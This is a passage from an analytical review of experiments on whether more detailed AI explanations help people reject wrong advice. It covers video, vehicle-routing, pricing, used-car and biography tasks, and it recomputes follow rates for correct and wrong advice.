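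They also interviewed 12 students and graduates who thought aloud during the task. One believed that a low level of vinegar taint should raise a wine's score, but the system had given it a contribution of −0.1 with an uncertainty of 1.0. She used that range to justify adding a point to her own estimate. Others interpreted the ranges based on how cautious they wanted to be. Two focused on the worst case and lowered their scores, while another accepted a borderline wine because its score might turn out to be above 50. The added detail gave people room to disagree with the system, but which way they disagreed depended on their own beliefs and preferences rather than on any sign that the system had made an error.

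### Accurate and inaccurate explanations

Nourani and colleagues' own experiment included wrong advice, although they studied how truthful explanations are rather than how detailed. Participants watched cooking videos and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person had cut an orange on a plate. An AI system also answered each question, getting 16 of 20 right. After each response, participants saw the correct answer.

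The researchers recruited 160 online workers and assigned 40 to each of four groups:

- One group saw the videos without any AI answers.
- One group saw the AI's answers without explanations.
- One group saw the answers with accurate explanations. These highlighted the parts of the video that the AI had relied on, gave scores for the action, object and location it had detected, and listed the three most likely combinations.
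- One group saw the same answers with inaccurate explanations, which the researchers had taken from other questions.

Without explanations, people agreed with the AI about 80% of the time. Accurate explanations raised agreement and made people faster and more accurate. People who saw inaccurate explanations also worked faster than those who saw none, but they agreed with the AI less and made more mistakes.

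These results do not support the idea that more detail makes people disagree. The group with accurate explanations had much more detail than the group with none, but it agreed with the AI more often. The other kind of explanation contained a similar amount of information and lowered agreement.

Nourani and colleagues conclude that accurate explanations helped people recognise the AI's errors. That is plausible, but they report agreement across all 20 questions together, without separating the 16 correct answers from the 4 wrong ones. Because the questions had only two possible answers, agreement and accuracy together determine both follow rates. Write A for overall agreement, J for accuracy and p for the share of questions that the AI got right. Then

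follow rate for correct advice = (A + J − (1 − p)) / 2p

follow rate for wrong advice = ½ + (A − J) / 2(1 − p).

With inaccurate explanations, agreement and accuracy were both lower than with no explanations, so people must have followed correct advice less often. This supports Nourani and colleagues' view that the group was relying on the AI too little. The group rejected wrong advice more often only if agreement fell by more than accuracy. Accurate explanations raised both figures, so people must have followed correct advice more often, but they rejected wrong advice more often only if accuracy rose by more than agreement.

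The table works through some invented figures for a system that is right 80% of the time.

| Hypothetical group | Agreement | Accuracy | Follow rate, correct advice | Follow rate, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.875 | 0.50 |
| Inaccurate explanation, equal falls | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Inaccurate explanation, agreement falls further | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
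| Accurate explanation, equal rises | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Accurate explanation, accuracy rises further | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.975 | 0.30 |

In the first row, people agree with the AI exactly as often as it is right, yet they accept half of its wrong answers. Agreement of about 80% therefore isn't evidence that people relied on the AI appropriately. In the fourth row, accuracy improves because people reject fewer of the AI's correct answers, though they are no better at catching its errors.

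Nourani and colleagues suggest that inaccurate explanations made people lose trust in the AI and quickly discount its answers. This would explain the combination of speed, disagreement and error, which they note is the opposite of automation bias. But the groups did not differ significantly in how accurate they thought the AI was, whether they gave a percentage or predicted its performance on new questions.

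The design of the interface suggests another explanation. Participants could click on a highlighted segment to jump to that point in the video. In the inaccurate version, the segments led to the wrong places, and the researchers had checked that they showed nothing relevant. Someone who jumped to such a segment to look for the orange would not find it and might reasonably answer no. That person would quickly and mistakenly disagree with a correct AI because the evidence was misleading, without having lost any trust in the AI. If this is what happened, the disagreement is still harmful, but it is weak evidence of how people respond when an explanation merely looks unconvincing.

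Accurate segments would have helped for the same reason. They let people check the AI's answer by watching a few seconds of video instead of searching several minutes, and Fok and Weld think explanations need to make this kind of checking possible.

### Varying the amount of explanation

Two other studies directly compared smaller and larger amounts of explanation, but they mainly examined what people thought of the system. Kizilcec's 2016 study looked at peer grades, which students give to one another's work. Springer and Whittaker, summarising earlier research, report that explaining how a system works may increase trust, while explaining further may make people think less of it. These effects depend on whether the system has behaved as the person expected.

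A student who expected a high grade and received a low one has had such a surprise. If more information then lowers the student's trust, that could be because the student found a real flaw in the grading, or because the information only gave them more to be unhappy about. A trust rating would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know which grades were wrong and whether students challenged those grades in particular.

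Springer and Whittaker built the E-meter, which rated how positive or negative a piece of writing was. It used a simple statistical model, trained on 6,249 short diary entries and the mood ratings that 164 people had given them. The model added up the emotional associations of individual words. One version of the E-meter showed only an overall gauge, which filled and turned greener as the text became more positive. The other also coloured each word the model recognised, so users could see how that word contributed to the total.

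The model was not very accurate, with predictions off by about 16 points on average on a scale from 0 to 100. Springer and Whittaker chose emotion partly because people know how they feel and can compare the system's reading with their own. The word colours would also have exposed some of the model's weaknesses. For example, a model that scores words separately could colour "happy" green in "not happy", and the writer would see the mistake at once.

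In the first study, 100 online workers used both versions, half starting with each. They expected the version with coloured words to perform better, but no longer thought so after using it. Their comments suggested that the colours were distracting and disrupted the simple ideas they had formed about how the system worked. A second study explored these reactions in more depth. Springer and Whittaker concluded that people may benefit from simplified feedback at first because it helps them develop a working idea of the system, even though it hides possible errors.

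The first study is good evidence that people's expectations of a detailed explanation can differ from their opinion after using it. Surveys that ask people whether they want more transparency may therefore be a poor guide to how they will react to it. But users did not have to accept or reject the E-meter's readings, so we can't tell from the results whether the coloured words helped them disagree with wrong readings. Springer and Whittaker could have tested this by asking people to rate their own mood before and after seeing the gauge, and checking whether they shifted their ratings toward it less often when it was far off.

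Without a test like this, a lower opinion of the detailed version is hard to interpret. People may have rated the system lower because they could see its mistakes, in which case the explanation worked as intended. Springer and Whittaker also cite an experiment in which people judged even random outputs to be moderately accurate, as evidence that high ratings can be undeserved.

Springer and Whittaker recommend progressive disclosure, which means starting with a simple display and revealing more detail later. This could keep new users from giving up on a useful system, but its effect on automation bias depends on what triggers the extra detail. They draw on a theory of persuasion in which people rely on quick impressions as long as a system does what they expect, and think carefully only after a surprise. If users get the detail only on request, they will probably ask for it when an output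 surprises them, even if the output is correct, but they would have no reason to ask when a wrong output looks plausible.

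## Simulated control tasks with graded levels of detail

In simulated control tasks, operators direct vehicles or plan routes with an automated adviser that is sometimes wrong, and they must accept or reject its advice. The display gives more or less detail about the adviser's plan, reasoning and uncertainty. Researchers decide beforehand which advice will be wrong, so they can measure how often operators follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice at each level of detail. This line of research is the most direct test of whether detail counteracts automation bias.

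### Three levels of transparency

Many of these experiments use a model that Jessie Chen and colleagues published in 2014 for the US Army Research Laboratory, called situation awareness-based agent transparency. The "agent" is the automated adviser. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, summarise its three levels:

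- Level 1 covers the adviser's goals, intentions and proposed actions.
- Level 2 adds the reasoning behind the advice.
- Level 3 adds what the adviser expects to happen if the operator follows the advice, and how uncertain that is.

For example, a display might show a recommended route for a drone, then add that the route avoids fog, then add an expected arrival time with a margin of error. The model specifies kinds of information rather than amounts, and researchers apply it differently, so the highest level may include uncertainty in one study but not in another.

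In an early test of the model, *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles on missions. An automated adviser recommended a plan, which participants could accept or reject for an alternative. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, higher transparency made people's use of the advice more accurate without slowing them down or adding to their workload, and it raised their trust. The greater accuracy could mean that people accepted more of the correct advice, rejected more of the wrong advice, or both. The higher trust is hard to reconcile with the idea that detail makes people disagree. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports that adding uncertainty to the display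 did not raise trust further.

### A convoy with a route adviser

The best evidence for the original claim comes from *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016). Sixty people recruited through a university guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city while watching camera feeds for armed civilians and answering messages from their commanders. An adviser called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes over three missions, 6 of which were wrong.

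The researchers assigned 20 participants to each of three displays. The first showed only that RoboLeader recommended a change. The second added a reason, such as dense fog in the area. The third also gave the age of the report on which that reason was based, such as one hour. The third display departs from the three-level model, because the age of a report is neither a projection nor a statement of uncertainty.

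Participants could always recognise a wrong suggestion, because the map showed possible events along the planned route and messages from command confirmed or ruled them out. Accepting a wrong suggestion therefore meets Jovchevski and colleagues' condition for automation bias, which is that contradicting evidence was available.

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives a fuller account of this experiment and describes a second one with 60 new participants. In the second experiment, the map also showed events on the alternative route, and RoboLeader gave longer explanations that covered the events on both routes and how much weight it had given each. The table shows follow rates calculated from the average number of errors in each group.

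| Experiment | Explanation | Follow rate, correct advice | Follow rate, wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 93% | 54% | 78% |
| First | Reason | 91% | 19% | 87% |
| First | Reason and age of report | 94% | 44% | 82% |
| Second | None | 69% | 17% | 73% |
| Second | Reasons and weights | 68% | 15% | 74% |
| Second | Reasons, weights and age of report | 74% | 25% | 74% |

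In the first experiment, adding a reason reduced how often people followed wrong advice by 35 percentage points. It reduced how often they followed correct advice by about 2 points, a drop that was not statistically significant. With an adviser that is right two times out of three, accuracy improves if the drop for wrong advice is more than twice the drop for correct advice, and here it was far more than twice as large. Calculated from the group averages, d′, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, rose from about 1.4 to 2.2.

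The reason may have helped by showing people what to check, which a recommendation alone does not do. An operator who reads "dense fog" can look for the fog on the map and recall what command said about it.

Adding the age of the report undid much of this benefit. Participants who saw it followed 44% of the wrong advice, significantly more than those who saw only a reason. Wright and colleagues had predicted this reversal, which makes it more credible, but the groups were small and people varied widely. Of the eight participants who accepted all six wrong suggestions, six were in the group without explanations. The 95% confidence intervals for the rate of following wrong advice were 37% to 72% without an explanation, 9% to 29% with a reason, and 26% to 62% with a reason and the report's age. The fall in overall accuracy when the age was added was not significant.

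It is also unclear why the extra item did harm. Wright and colleagues suggest that it created ambiguity, which encouraged people to defer to RoboLeader. An operator who learns that a report of fog is an hour old might wonder whether it is more current than the message from command. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a separate analysis of eye movements, concludes that people who saw the third display were more likely overwhelmed than complacent. The workload measures give this little support, because overall workload did not differ significantly between the groups, and people with the third display tended to report less time pressure and frustration than those with the second. The extra item also added only a few characters to read. The experiment shows that this addition did harm, but it cannot establish that there is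 a general limit on how much detail people can use.

Participants accepted the fewest wrong suggestions with the display that gave only a reason, but they rated it lowest for trust and usability. A designer who chose between the three displays by asking users would probably have rejected the one with which they performed best.

The second experiment did not reproduce the benefit of giving reasons. The display had no significant effect on how often people accepted wrong suggestions, though acceptance was highest with the most detail. People without an explanation already accepted only 17% of wrong suggestions, which left little for an explanation to improve.

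Of the two groups that got no explanations, the one in the second experiment knew more about the routes but no more about RoboLeader's reasoning. Its follow rate was 38 percentage points lower for wrong advice, but also 24 points lower for correct advice. Correct advice was twice as common as wrong advice, so overall accuracy was lower too. This pattern is close to blanket distrust. However, people in the second experiment had to weigh events on two routes, so some of the extra rejections may have been misjudgements on a harder task. The researchers also recruited the two groups separately, which makes the comparison weaker than one within a single experiment.

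### Choosing between two vehicles

A research group at the University of Western Australia has since run a series of larger experiments with a different task, in which participants choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. The vehicles differ in travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them, and each mission weights these factors differently. Conditions along the way, such as rain, can raise or lower a vehicle's scores. An adviser called the Recommender proposes one vehicle, and participants accept it or choose the other. After every mission, they learn whether the advice was correct.

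The low-detail display showed how much weight the Recommender gave each factor. The high-detail display also showed which vehicle it rated better on each factor, with bar graphs of how it calculated the scores. When the Recommender gave wrong advice, it had overlooked a condition or miscalculated its effect. On the high-detail display, the error appeared as a missing symbol or a wrong number, which participants could check against the map. The researchers included some missions where the Recommender made such a mistake but still chose the right vehicle, so that participants could not rely on rejecting every suggestion that contained an error.

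This design should help people reject only the wrong advice, because the extra detail exposes the errors. Tatasciore and two co-authors (2024) tested it on 131 students, who each judged 100 missions at each level of detail. The Recommender was right 75% of the time. The 64 students who saw no confidence display followed correct advice 85% of the time with low detail and 91% with high detail. They followed wrong advice at nearly the same rate with both, 28% and 27%. Their accuracy rose from about 82% to 87%, almost entirely because they rejected less of the correct advice.

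The extra detail improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong, with d′ rising from 1.79 to 2.18. But it also made them more inclined to agree, with c moving from −0.23 to −0.40 (lower values mean a stronger tendency to accept). Both changes increased acceptance of correct advice, but their effects on acceptance of wrong advice roughly cancelled out. Under the signal detection model, the follow rate for wrong advice would have fallen by about 6 percentage points if people's inclination to agree had not changed.

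*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in two further experiments, with 73 and 88 students and a Recommender that was right 80% of the time. In the first, students followed correct advice 88% of the time with low detail and 92% with high detail. Neither experiment found a significant effect of detail on how often students rejected wrong advice.

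The paper also combines six experiments that the group had run with this task. On average, more detail led people to accept more correct advice, decide faster, report less workload and trust the adviser more. It also improved sensitivity, but it did not increase the rejection of wrong advice, and it made people more inclined to agree with the adviser. The analysis covers only one group's experiments on one task, but it includes the group's weaker results as well as its successes.

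These findings contradict the claim that detail makes people disagree, since they show neither selective rejection nor blanket distrust of the AI's advice. More detail mainly reduced underreliance, which is a benefit, but overreliance stayed about the same.

The two tasks may have produced different results because the explanations helped in different ways. RoboLeader's reason gave a busy operator one fact to compare with a message. The Recommender's graphs made the task easier by sparing people much of the arithmetic. People may have used the graphs mainly to satisfy themselves that the advice looked right. The faster decisions are consistent with this, but none of these experiments tracked where people looked. Differences between the displays without explanations could also matter, since people accepted 54% of wrong advice in Wright and colleagues' first experiment and 28% with Tatasciore's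 low-detail display.

More detail has also made overreliance worse in at least one experiment. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites a 2021 study by Bhaskara and colleagues in which people with a more transparent display rejected wrong advice less often and became worse at telling it from correct advice.

### Reliability and stakes

Gegoff and colleagues assigned 193 people to a version of the Recommender that was right about 65% or 90% of the time, with a medium or high level of detail. The medium display already showed the Recommender's final scores, and the high one added how it had calculated them.

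With medium detail, people accepted correct advice less often from the less reliable version. High detail removed this difference. The researchers counted an acceptance only when the participant also judged correctly whether the Recommender's information was accurate, so these rates do not simply measure how often people followed the advice. By this measure, acceptance of correct advice averaged 94% with high detail and 88% with medium detail.

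People did not reject wrong advice more often. With the more reliable version, they accepted 35% of wrong advice at high detail and 33% at medium detail. With the less reliable version, people given high detail accepted 24%. This fits the effort account, which predicts that people will check less when errors are rarer, even if checking is just as easy. But the figures for the more reliable version are imprecise, because at most 12 of its 120 missions included wrong advice.

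Tatasciore and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, more detail also did not offset the loss of accuracy caused by severe time pressure or by having to do another task at the same time. Operators are most likely to need an adviser's help under these conditions, which also make checking harder.

The evidence on whether higher stakes help is mixed. Tatasciore and colleagues report that *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) found that people verified advice more often and rejected more of the wrong advice when mistakes cost them more of their bonus. Tatasciore and colleagues used the same kind of penalty in their first experiment and found no effect on accuracy.

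### Showing the adviser's confidence

Tatasciore's 2024 experiment also tested a confidence display. For 67 of the students, the Recommender displayed on each mission whether it was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. The researchers had explained that these labels meant 60% and 90%, and the advice was correct at those rates.

| Detail | Stated confidence | Follow rate, correct advice | Follow rate, wrong advice |
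|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Somewhat | 85% | 26% |
| Low | Highly | 89% | 38% |
| High | Somewhat | 89% | 25% |
| High | Highly | 93% | 33% |

When the Recommender was less confident, people followed its advice less often, whether it was correct or wrong. Although the drop was larger for wrong advice, d′ did not change significantly, so people had become more cautious without getting better at recognising errors. Across all missions, students who saw the confidence display were no more accurate than those who did not. The researchers had expected low confidence to prompt people to study the detailed display more closely, but the effect of stated confidence on accuracy did not depend on the level of detail. The rates for wrong advice at high confidence are based on only five missions per person with each display.

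Confidence displays can work better when low confidence means that the advice is probably wrong. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots used an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence showed less automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. The aid was right 89% of the time when it was confident and 25% when it was not, so rejecting all its low-confidence advice was a good strategy. Some pilots did this and avoided many errors, but they also rejected the low-confidence advice that was correct.

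### Choosing the level of detail, and removing the recommendation

People might study detail more carefully if they had asked for it. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this by letting participants choose between the low-detail and high-detail displays on each mission, which resembles the progressive disclosure that Springer and Whittaker recommend. Participants chose high detail on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although choosing it added no waiting time. About a sixth of participants in the first experiment and a quarter in the second never chose it. Having the choice did not make people more accurate than always seeing the low-detail display or always seeing the high-detail one.

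In the first experiment, people asked for detail mostly on missions they considered difficult. They had to make this request before seeing the advice, so they could not have been reacting to a suspicious recommendation. In the second experiment, they could ask for detail at any time and still did no better.

*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) instead tested the effect of removing the recommendation. 142 students received no, medium or high levels of additional information and chose vehicles in two blocks of missions, one with a recommendation and one without. Those who had additional information also judged whether it was accurate, and did so better without a recommendation. This suggests that a recommendation makes people examine the supporting information less closely.

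Yet people chose the right vehicle more often when they had a recommendation, and the additional information significantly improved their choices only when they had one. Descriptive advice may therefore keep people more alert without improving their decisions. Adam and colleagues' crisis hotline experiment suggested a similar trade-off, since replacing recommendations with flags weakened the unbiased model's influence as well as the biased model's.

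### Reviews of automation transparency

Reviews of this research are more favourable than the follow rates might suggest. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites reviews and meta-analyses published between 2020 and 2023, which found that higher transparency can make people use automation more accurately without slowing them down or adding to their workload. The Australian experiments found the same, but accuracy improved mainly because people accepted correct advice more often. A review that combines accuracy scores cannot separate that kind of improvement from a fall in automation bias.

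*Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that people in a simulated ship collision-avoidance task also followed an imperfect aid more often, and performed better, when the instructions explained which features of the situation it used. Haubitz and colleagues found that describing a simple forecasting method had the opposite effect, so learning how a system works does not consistently make people agree with it more or less.

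### Limits of the simulations

Most of these participants were students with at most an hour or two of training, and they were still learning during the experiments. In Tatasciore and colleagues' second experiment, high detail made no difference to accuracy in the first block of missions but improved it in the last. Experienced operators might use the displays better, and *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that studies with experts in more realistic simulators have generally found benefits. But those studies do not always ask people to accept or reject advice. For example, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 professional navigators interpret information from an autonomous collision-avoidance system (*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*).

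The researchers also scripted the Recommender's errors. It could fail in only two ways, and the students knew both before they started. It was wrong often enough for them to practise catching its mistakes, and they received feedback after every mission. Even with this help, they accepted about a quarter of the wrong advice. Operators of a real system may meet an unfamiliar kind of error after months of correct advice, and may never find out that they accepted it.

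Finally, the Recommender's graphs were built to show the actual calculation behind its advice, including any mistakes, so anyone who checked them carefully could find the fault. Nourani and colleagues' experiment showed that inaccurate explanations can mislead people into rejecting correct answers. A system that produces its explanation separately from its answer could also mislead people into accepting wrong ones. If it overlooked the rain when choosing a vehicle but included it in the graph, an operator who checked the graph against the map would find nothing missing and have more reason to accept the wrong choice.

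## Online experiments with lay participants

Online experiments pay members of the public a small fee to judge things like apartment prices or used cars with an AI's help, after a few minutes of instruction. These participants know less about the system than those in the simulated control tasks, most of whom were students who had practised with one adviser. But the samples are larger, the advice often comes from a working model rather than a script, and the explanations are closer to those in common use, such as feature attributions and short written reasons.

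### Showing how a model calculates its answer

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the sale prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood. Participants were also shown each price as estimated by a linear regression model, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed amount and adds up the results. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either the whole calculation or only the estimate. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded estimate for all but one of the test apartments, so almost the only difference between the groups was how the model was displayed.

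The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it valued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one. People who could see the calculation were better placed to notice this flaw. Yet in the first experiment, with 1,250 people, they stayed closer to the model's inflated price for an invented apartment of this kind than those who couldn't. The second experiment, with 750 new participants, had the same result with all prices divided by ten, a change made in case New York prices had confused people.

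Both experiments also included a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model overpriced. People who saw the calculation estimated its sale price less accurately than people who saw only the result, and people who had no model did best.

For ordinary apartments, people would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model. Those who saw the two-feature calculation followed the model no more closely than those who saw only the result of the eight-feature one. Those who saw the eight-feature calculation, the most detailed display, deviated most from the model's predictions and made the largest errors.

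Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this last comparison, although the pattern appeared in both experiments. They suggest that some people may have thought the eight-feature calculation was wrong because it subtracted money for each extra room, which it did to correct for overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms. If so, people were rejecting good estimates because part of the explanation seemed wrong.

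Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people missed the large errors because the calculation overloaded them with information. Another possible cause was that participants in the first two experiments guessed the model's estimate before seeing it. Those who saw the calculation guessed well, so they already had a high number in mind. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the guessing and used only the two-feature model, but people who saw the calculation still stayed closer to the inflated prices. Some participants also saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning led people to move further from the model's estimate, and among those who saw it, the calculation made no significant difference.

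A calculation with only two features may be too simple to cause overload. It might instead have made the inflated price look justified, which the warning would also have counteracted. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they learned about the model, and seeing the calculation did no harm. Both explanations fit this result, because these people had already considered each apartment for themselves. The evidence about large errors comes from only three unusual apartments, so it may not apply to subtler mistakes.

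### Splitting a recommendation into parts

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested a different kind of detail. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. The language model GPT-5.1 judged each car separately from its photographs, its specifications, and both together. Everyone saw the combined verdict. Half of the participants also saw the two separate verdicts, and half received a short written explanation for each verdict they saw. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right for 75% of them.

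| Version | Follow rate, correct advice | Follow rate, wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict only | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts added | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
| Explanation added | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
| Separate verdicts and explanations added | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |

People agreed with the AI most often when they saw the most detail. Averaged over the versions with and without explanations, the separate verdicts raised the follow rate for correct advice from 69.8% to 74.7%. They also reduced the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 41.9% to 35.8%, so the follow rate for wrong advice rose from 58.1% to 64.2%. Joint accuracy was

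0.75 × 0.698 + 0.25 × 0.419 = 0.628 without the separate verdicts, and

0.75 × 0.747 + 0.25 × 0.358 = 0.650 with them.

Accuracy therefore rose by about 2 percentage points, although people caught fewer of the AI's errors. This gain was not statistically significant, but the changes in both follow rates were. If the AI had been right about fewer than roughly 55% of the cars, the same changes would have made people less accurate.

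The signal detection measures lead to the same conclusion. With the most detailed version, people were much readier to agree than with the least detailed one (c was −0.56 rather than −0.31), but hardly better at recognising errors (d′ was about 0.38 rather than 0.31). Accepting every verdict would have made them right 75% of the time, which is better than any of the four groups did.

Seeing the separate verdicts changed people's behavior mainly on cars where the two verdicts matched. On those cars, it raised how often people followed correct advice from 71% to 80%, and wrong advice from 62.5% to 75%. When the verdicts conflicted, people behaved almost the same whether or not they could see the conflict. Mishra and colleagues had expected the separate verdicts to help most in these cases, because people might treat the conflict as a warning.

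The researchers had made the AI equally accurate whether the verdicts matched or not, so a match was no reason for confidence, and people lost nothing by ignoring conflicts. Both verdicts also came from the same language model, which could make the same mistake twice. In a real system, conflicting verdicts might well be a sign of error, and people could perhaps have learned to use them if they had received feedback.

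The written explanations also increased agreement, but with less apparent harm. With explanations, participants followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%, and wrong advice 62.3% of the time, up from 60.0%, though the increase for wrong advice was not significant. Accuracy improved significantly, by about 3 points. However, Mishra and colleagues found no evidence that the explanations affected responses to correct and wrong advice differently, so the benefit probably came from people agreeing more often with an AI that was more accurate than they were.

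### Explanations compared with none

Other experiments have compared explanations with no explanation. *The effects of explanations on automation bias* (Vered, Livni and colleagues, 2023) tested several kinds of explanation in a simulated radiology task and a version of Coloured Trails, a game used in research on decision-making. The explanations did not reduce errors caused by relying too much on the system, and sometimes increased them, but they saved time and often improved accuracy. Where accuracy improved, it was probably because people accepted more of the correct advice, as participants with a more transparent adviser did in the Australian vehicle experiments.

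*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) examined whether explanations help a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. According to Mishra and colleagues, it found that explanations made people accept more of the AI's advice, whether it was correct or wrong. Mishra and colleagues also report that in a later experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, feature attributions led people to accept more correct advice without rejecting less of the wrong advice. Explanations did not make people reject more wrong advice in either study.

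An explanation might also have opposing effects that partly cancel out. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) gave 200 people a price classification task and AI advice, either with or without feature attributions. They counted how often people gave up a correct first answer for a wrong one from the AI. People who found the system more transparent did this less often, other things being equal. But they also considered the AI more competent and held it more responsible for the decision, and both were associated with accepting more wrong advice. The researchers found no comparable effects for correct advice.

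This resembles the model by Schemmer and colleagues, in which explanations increase both understanding and trust. However, Matschak and colleagues randomized only the explanations. People who trusted the AI more may have differed in other ways, so the evidence for the separate effects of trust and responsibility is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect of an explanation.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) studied parole decisions and found that explanations based on fairness criteria had no significant effect on automation bias but slightly improved performance. The researchers balanced the explanations so that the explanations alone gave people no advantage, which makes the experiment a weak test of whether explanations can expose errors.

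#### Familiarity and expertise

*I Can Do Better Than Your AI* (Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues, 2019) examined whether explanations affect people differently when they think they know the task. In the study's game, 529 people repeatedly ordered a cheap or an expensive dish and shared the bill with two simulated diners. The best choice depended on how the other diners reacted to earlier orders. An adviser called the Dining Guru recommended a dish, and some participants also saw a bar chart of the predicted points for each choice.

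Overall, the chart did not change how often people followed the adviser. It had an effect only in the quarter of participants who said they were least familiar with such games, who followed the adviser about 40% of the time with the chart and 30% without. People who claimed more familiarity followed the adviser less, although they said they trusted it more. They also tended to do worse on a test of the rules, so they seem to have resisted the advice out of overconfidence rather than skill at spotting errors.

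Schaffer and colleagues also varied the quality of the advice. The best version recommended the best dish 78% of the time and the worst version 60%, while participants chose it 59% of the time. Only participants who saw the chart or had to enter their own estimates of the other diners' behaviour could notice errors in the advice. If people had used the chart to find errors, it should have made them follow the worse versions less. The researchers tested for interactions of this kind but report none involving the chart that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

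The paper concludes that explanations led to automation bias among people who reported more familiarity. Halfway through, participants estimated how often the other diners had reciprocated their choices, and among those who claimed the most familiarity, people who saw the chart gave worse estimates. This is different from measuring whether they accepted wrong advice. The chart may have drawn their attention away from the game, which could make errors harder to notice. But Schaffer and colleagues did not report separate follow rates for correct and wrong recommendations, so it is unclear whether this happened.

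### Disagreement prompted by gendered words

In most of these experiments, explanations increased agreement or left it unchanged. The experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues is more informative about the original claim because one of its explanations made people disagree more. This would help counteract automation bias if the extra disagreement occurred when the AI was wrong.

The researchers asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. They had trained two models on separate vocabularies. One used words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other used words that predict gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife", and less obvious ones such as "engineering". They then picked biographies for which both models gave the same answer. One group saw the models' recommendations with the job-related words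 highlighted, another with the gendered words highlighted, and a third with no highlighting.

The models were simple enough to explain accurately, so the highlighted words were the ones each model had used. This avoids the problem in Nourani and colleagues' experiment, where inaccurate explanations pointed people to misleading evidence.

People who saw gendered words highlighted overrode the AI most often. Participants' accuracy was 59.5% without highlighting, 56.9% with job-related words highlighted and 58.0% with gendered words highlighted, but the differences were not significant. The AI was right about 8 of the 14 biographies, so someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 57.1%.

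Participants who saw gendered words highlighted agreed with the AI less than those who saw no highlighting, and they were also slightly less accurate. Schoeffer and colleagues report that these participants overrode significantly more correct recommendations and somewhat more wrong ones. The ratio of useful to harmful overrides did not improve.

The result looks slightly better when the two kinds of highlighting are compared. The McCombs School of Business summary reports a 4.5-point difference in overrides. Combined with the accuracy figures, this implies that people who saw gendered words followed correct advice about 3 points less often, and wrong advice about 6 points less often, than those who saw job-related words. With this AI, accuracy improves only if the fall for wrong advice is more than 1.33 times the fall for correct advice, so the gendered words did slightly better. But the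 gain in accuracy was only 1 point, which could easily be chance, and the group without highlighting did better than both.

#### Why suspicion did not find the errors

The choice of biographies helps to explain the result. Twelve of the 14 recommendations fitted a gender stereotype, with the AI calling a woman a teacher or a man a professor. Six of these were right and six were wrong. The other two went against the stereotype, and both were right. A person who rejected every stereotypical recommendation and accepted the other two would therefore have got 8 out of 14, the same as a person who accepted everything.

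The highlighted words gave people a reason to suspect the AI of bias, but it applied equally to the AI's correct and wrong answers. To tell these apart, people had to find something in the biography that clearly showed the person's job. If most of the stereotypical recommendations had been wrong, such an explanation could have improved accuracy without making people any better at judging individual cases.

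People also overrode the AI more often when they thought it was unfair. Those who gave it the lowest fairness rating overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% among those who gave it the highest. As fairness ratings fell in the group that saw gendered words, useful and harmful overrides rose at about the same rate. Participants rated the AI after finishing the task, so some may have called it unfair because they had often disagreed with it.

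The extra overrides had one benefit, which was a smaller gender gap in errors. Without highlighting, people wrongly classified 41.3% of the female professors as teachers but only 21.9% of the male ones, a gap of about 19 points. Highlighting gendered words shrank the gap to 9.7 points, because people made this mistake less often for women and more often for men. Someone whose main concern is equal treatment might welcome this, even though the total number of mistakes did not fall. Highlighting job-related words widened the gap but made the AI seem fairer, although its recommendations were identical.

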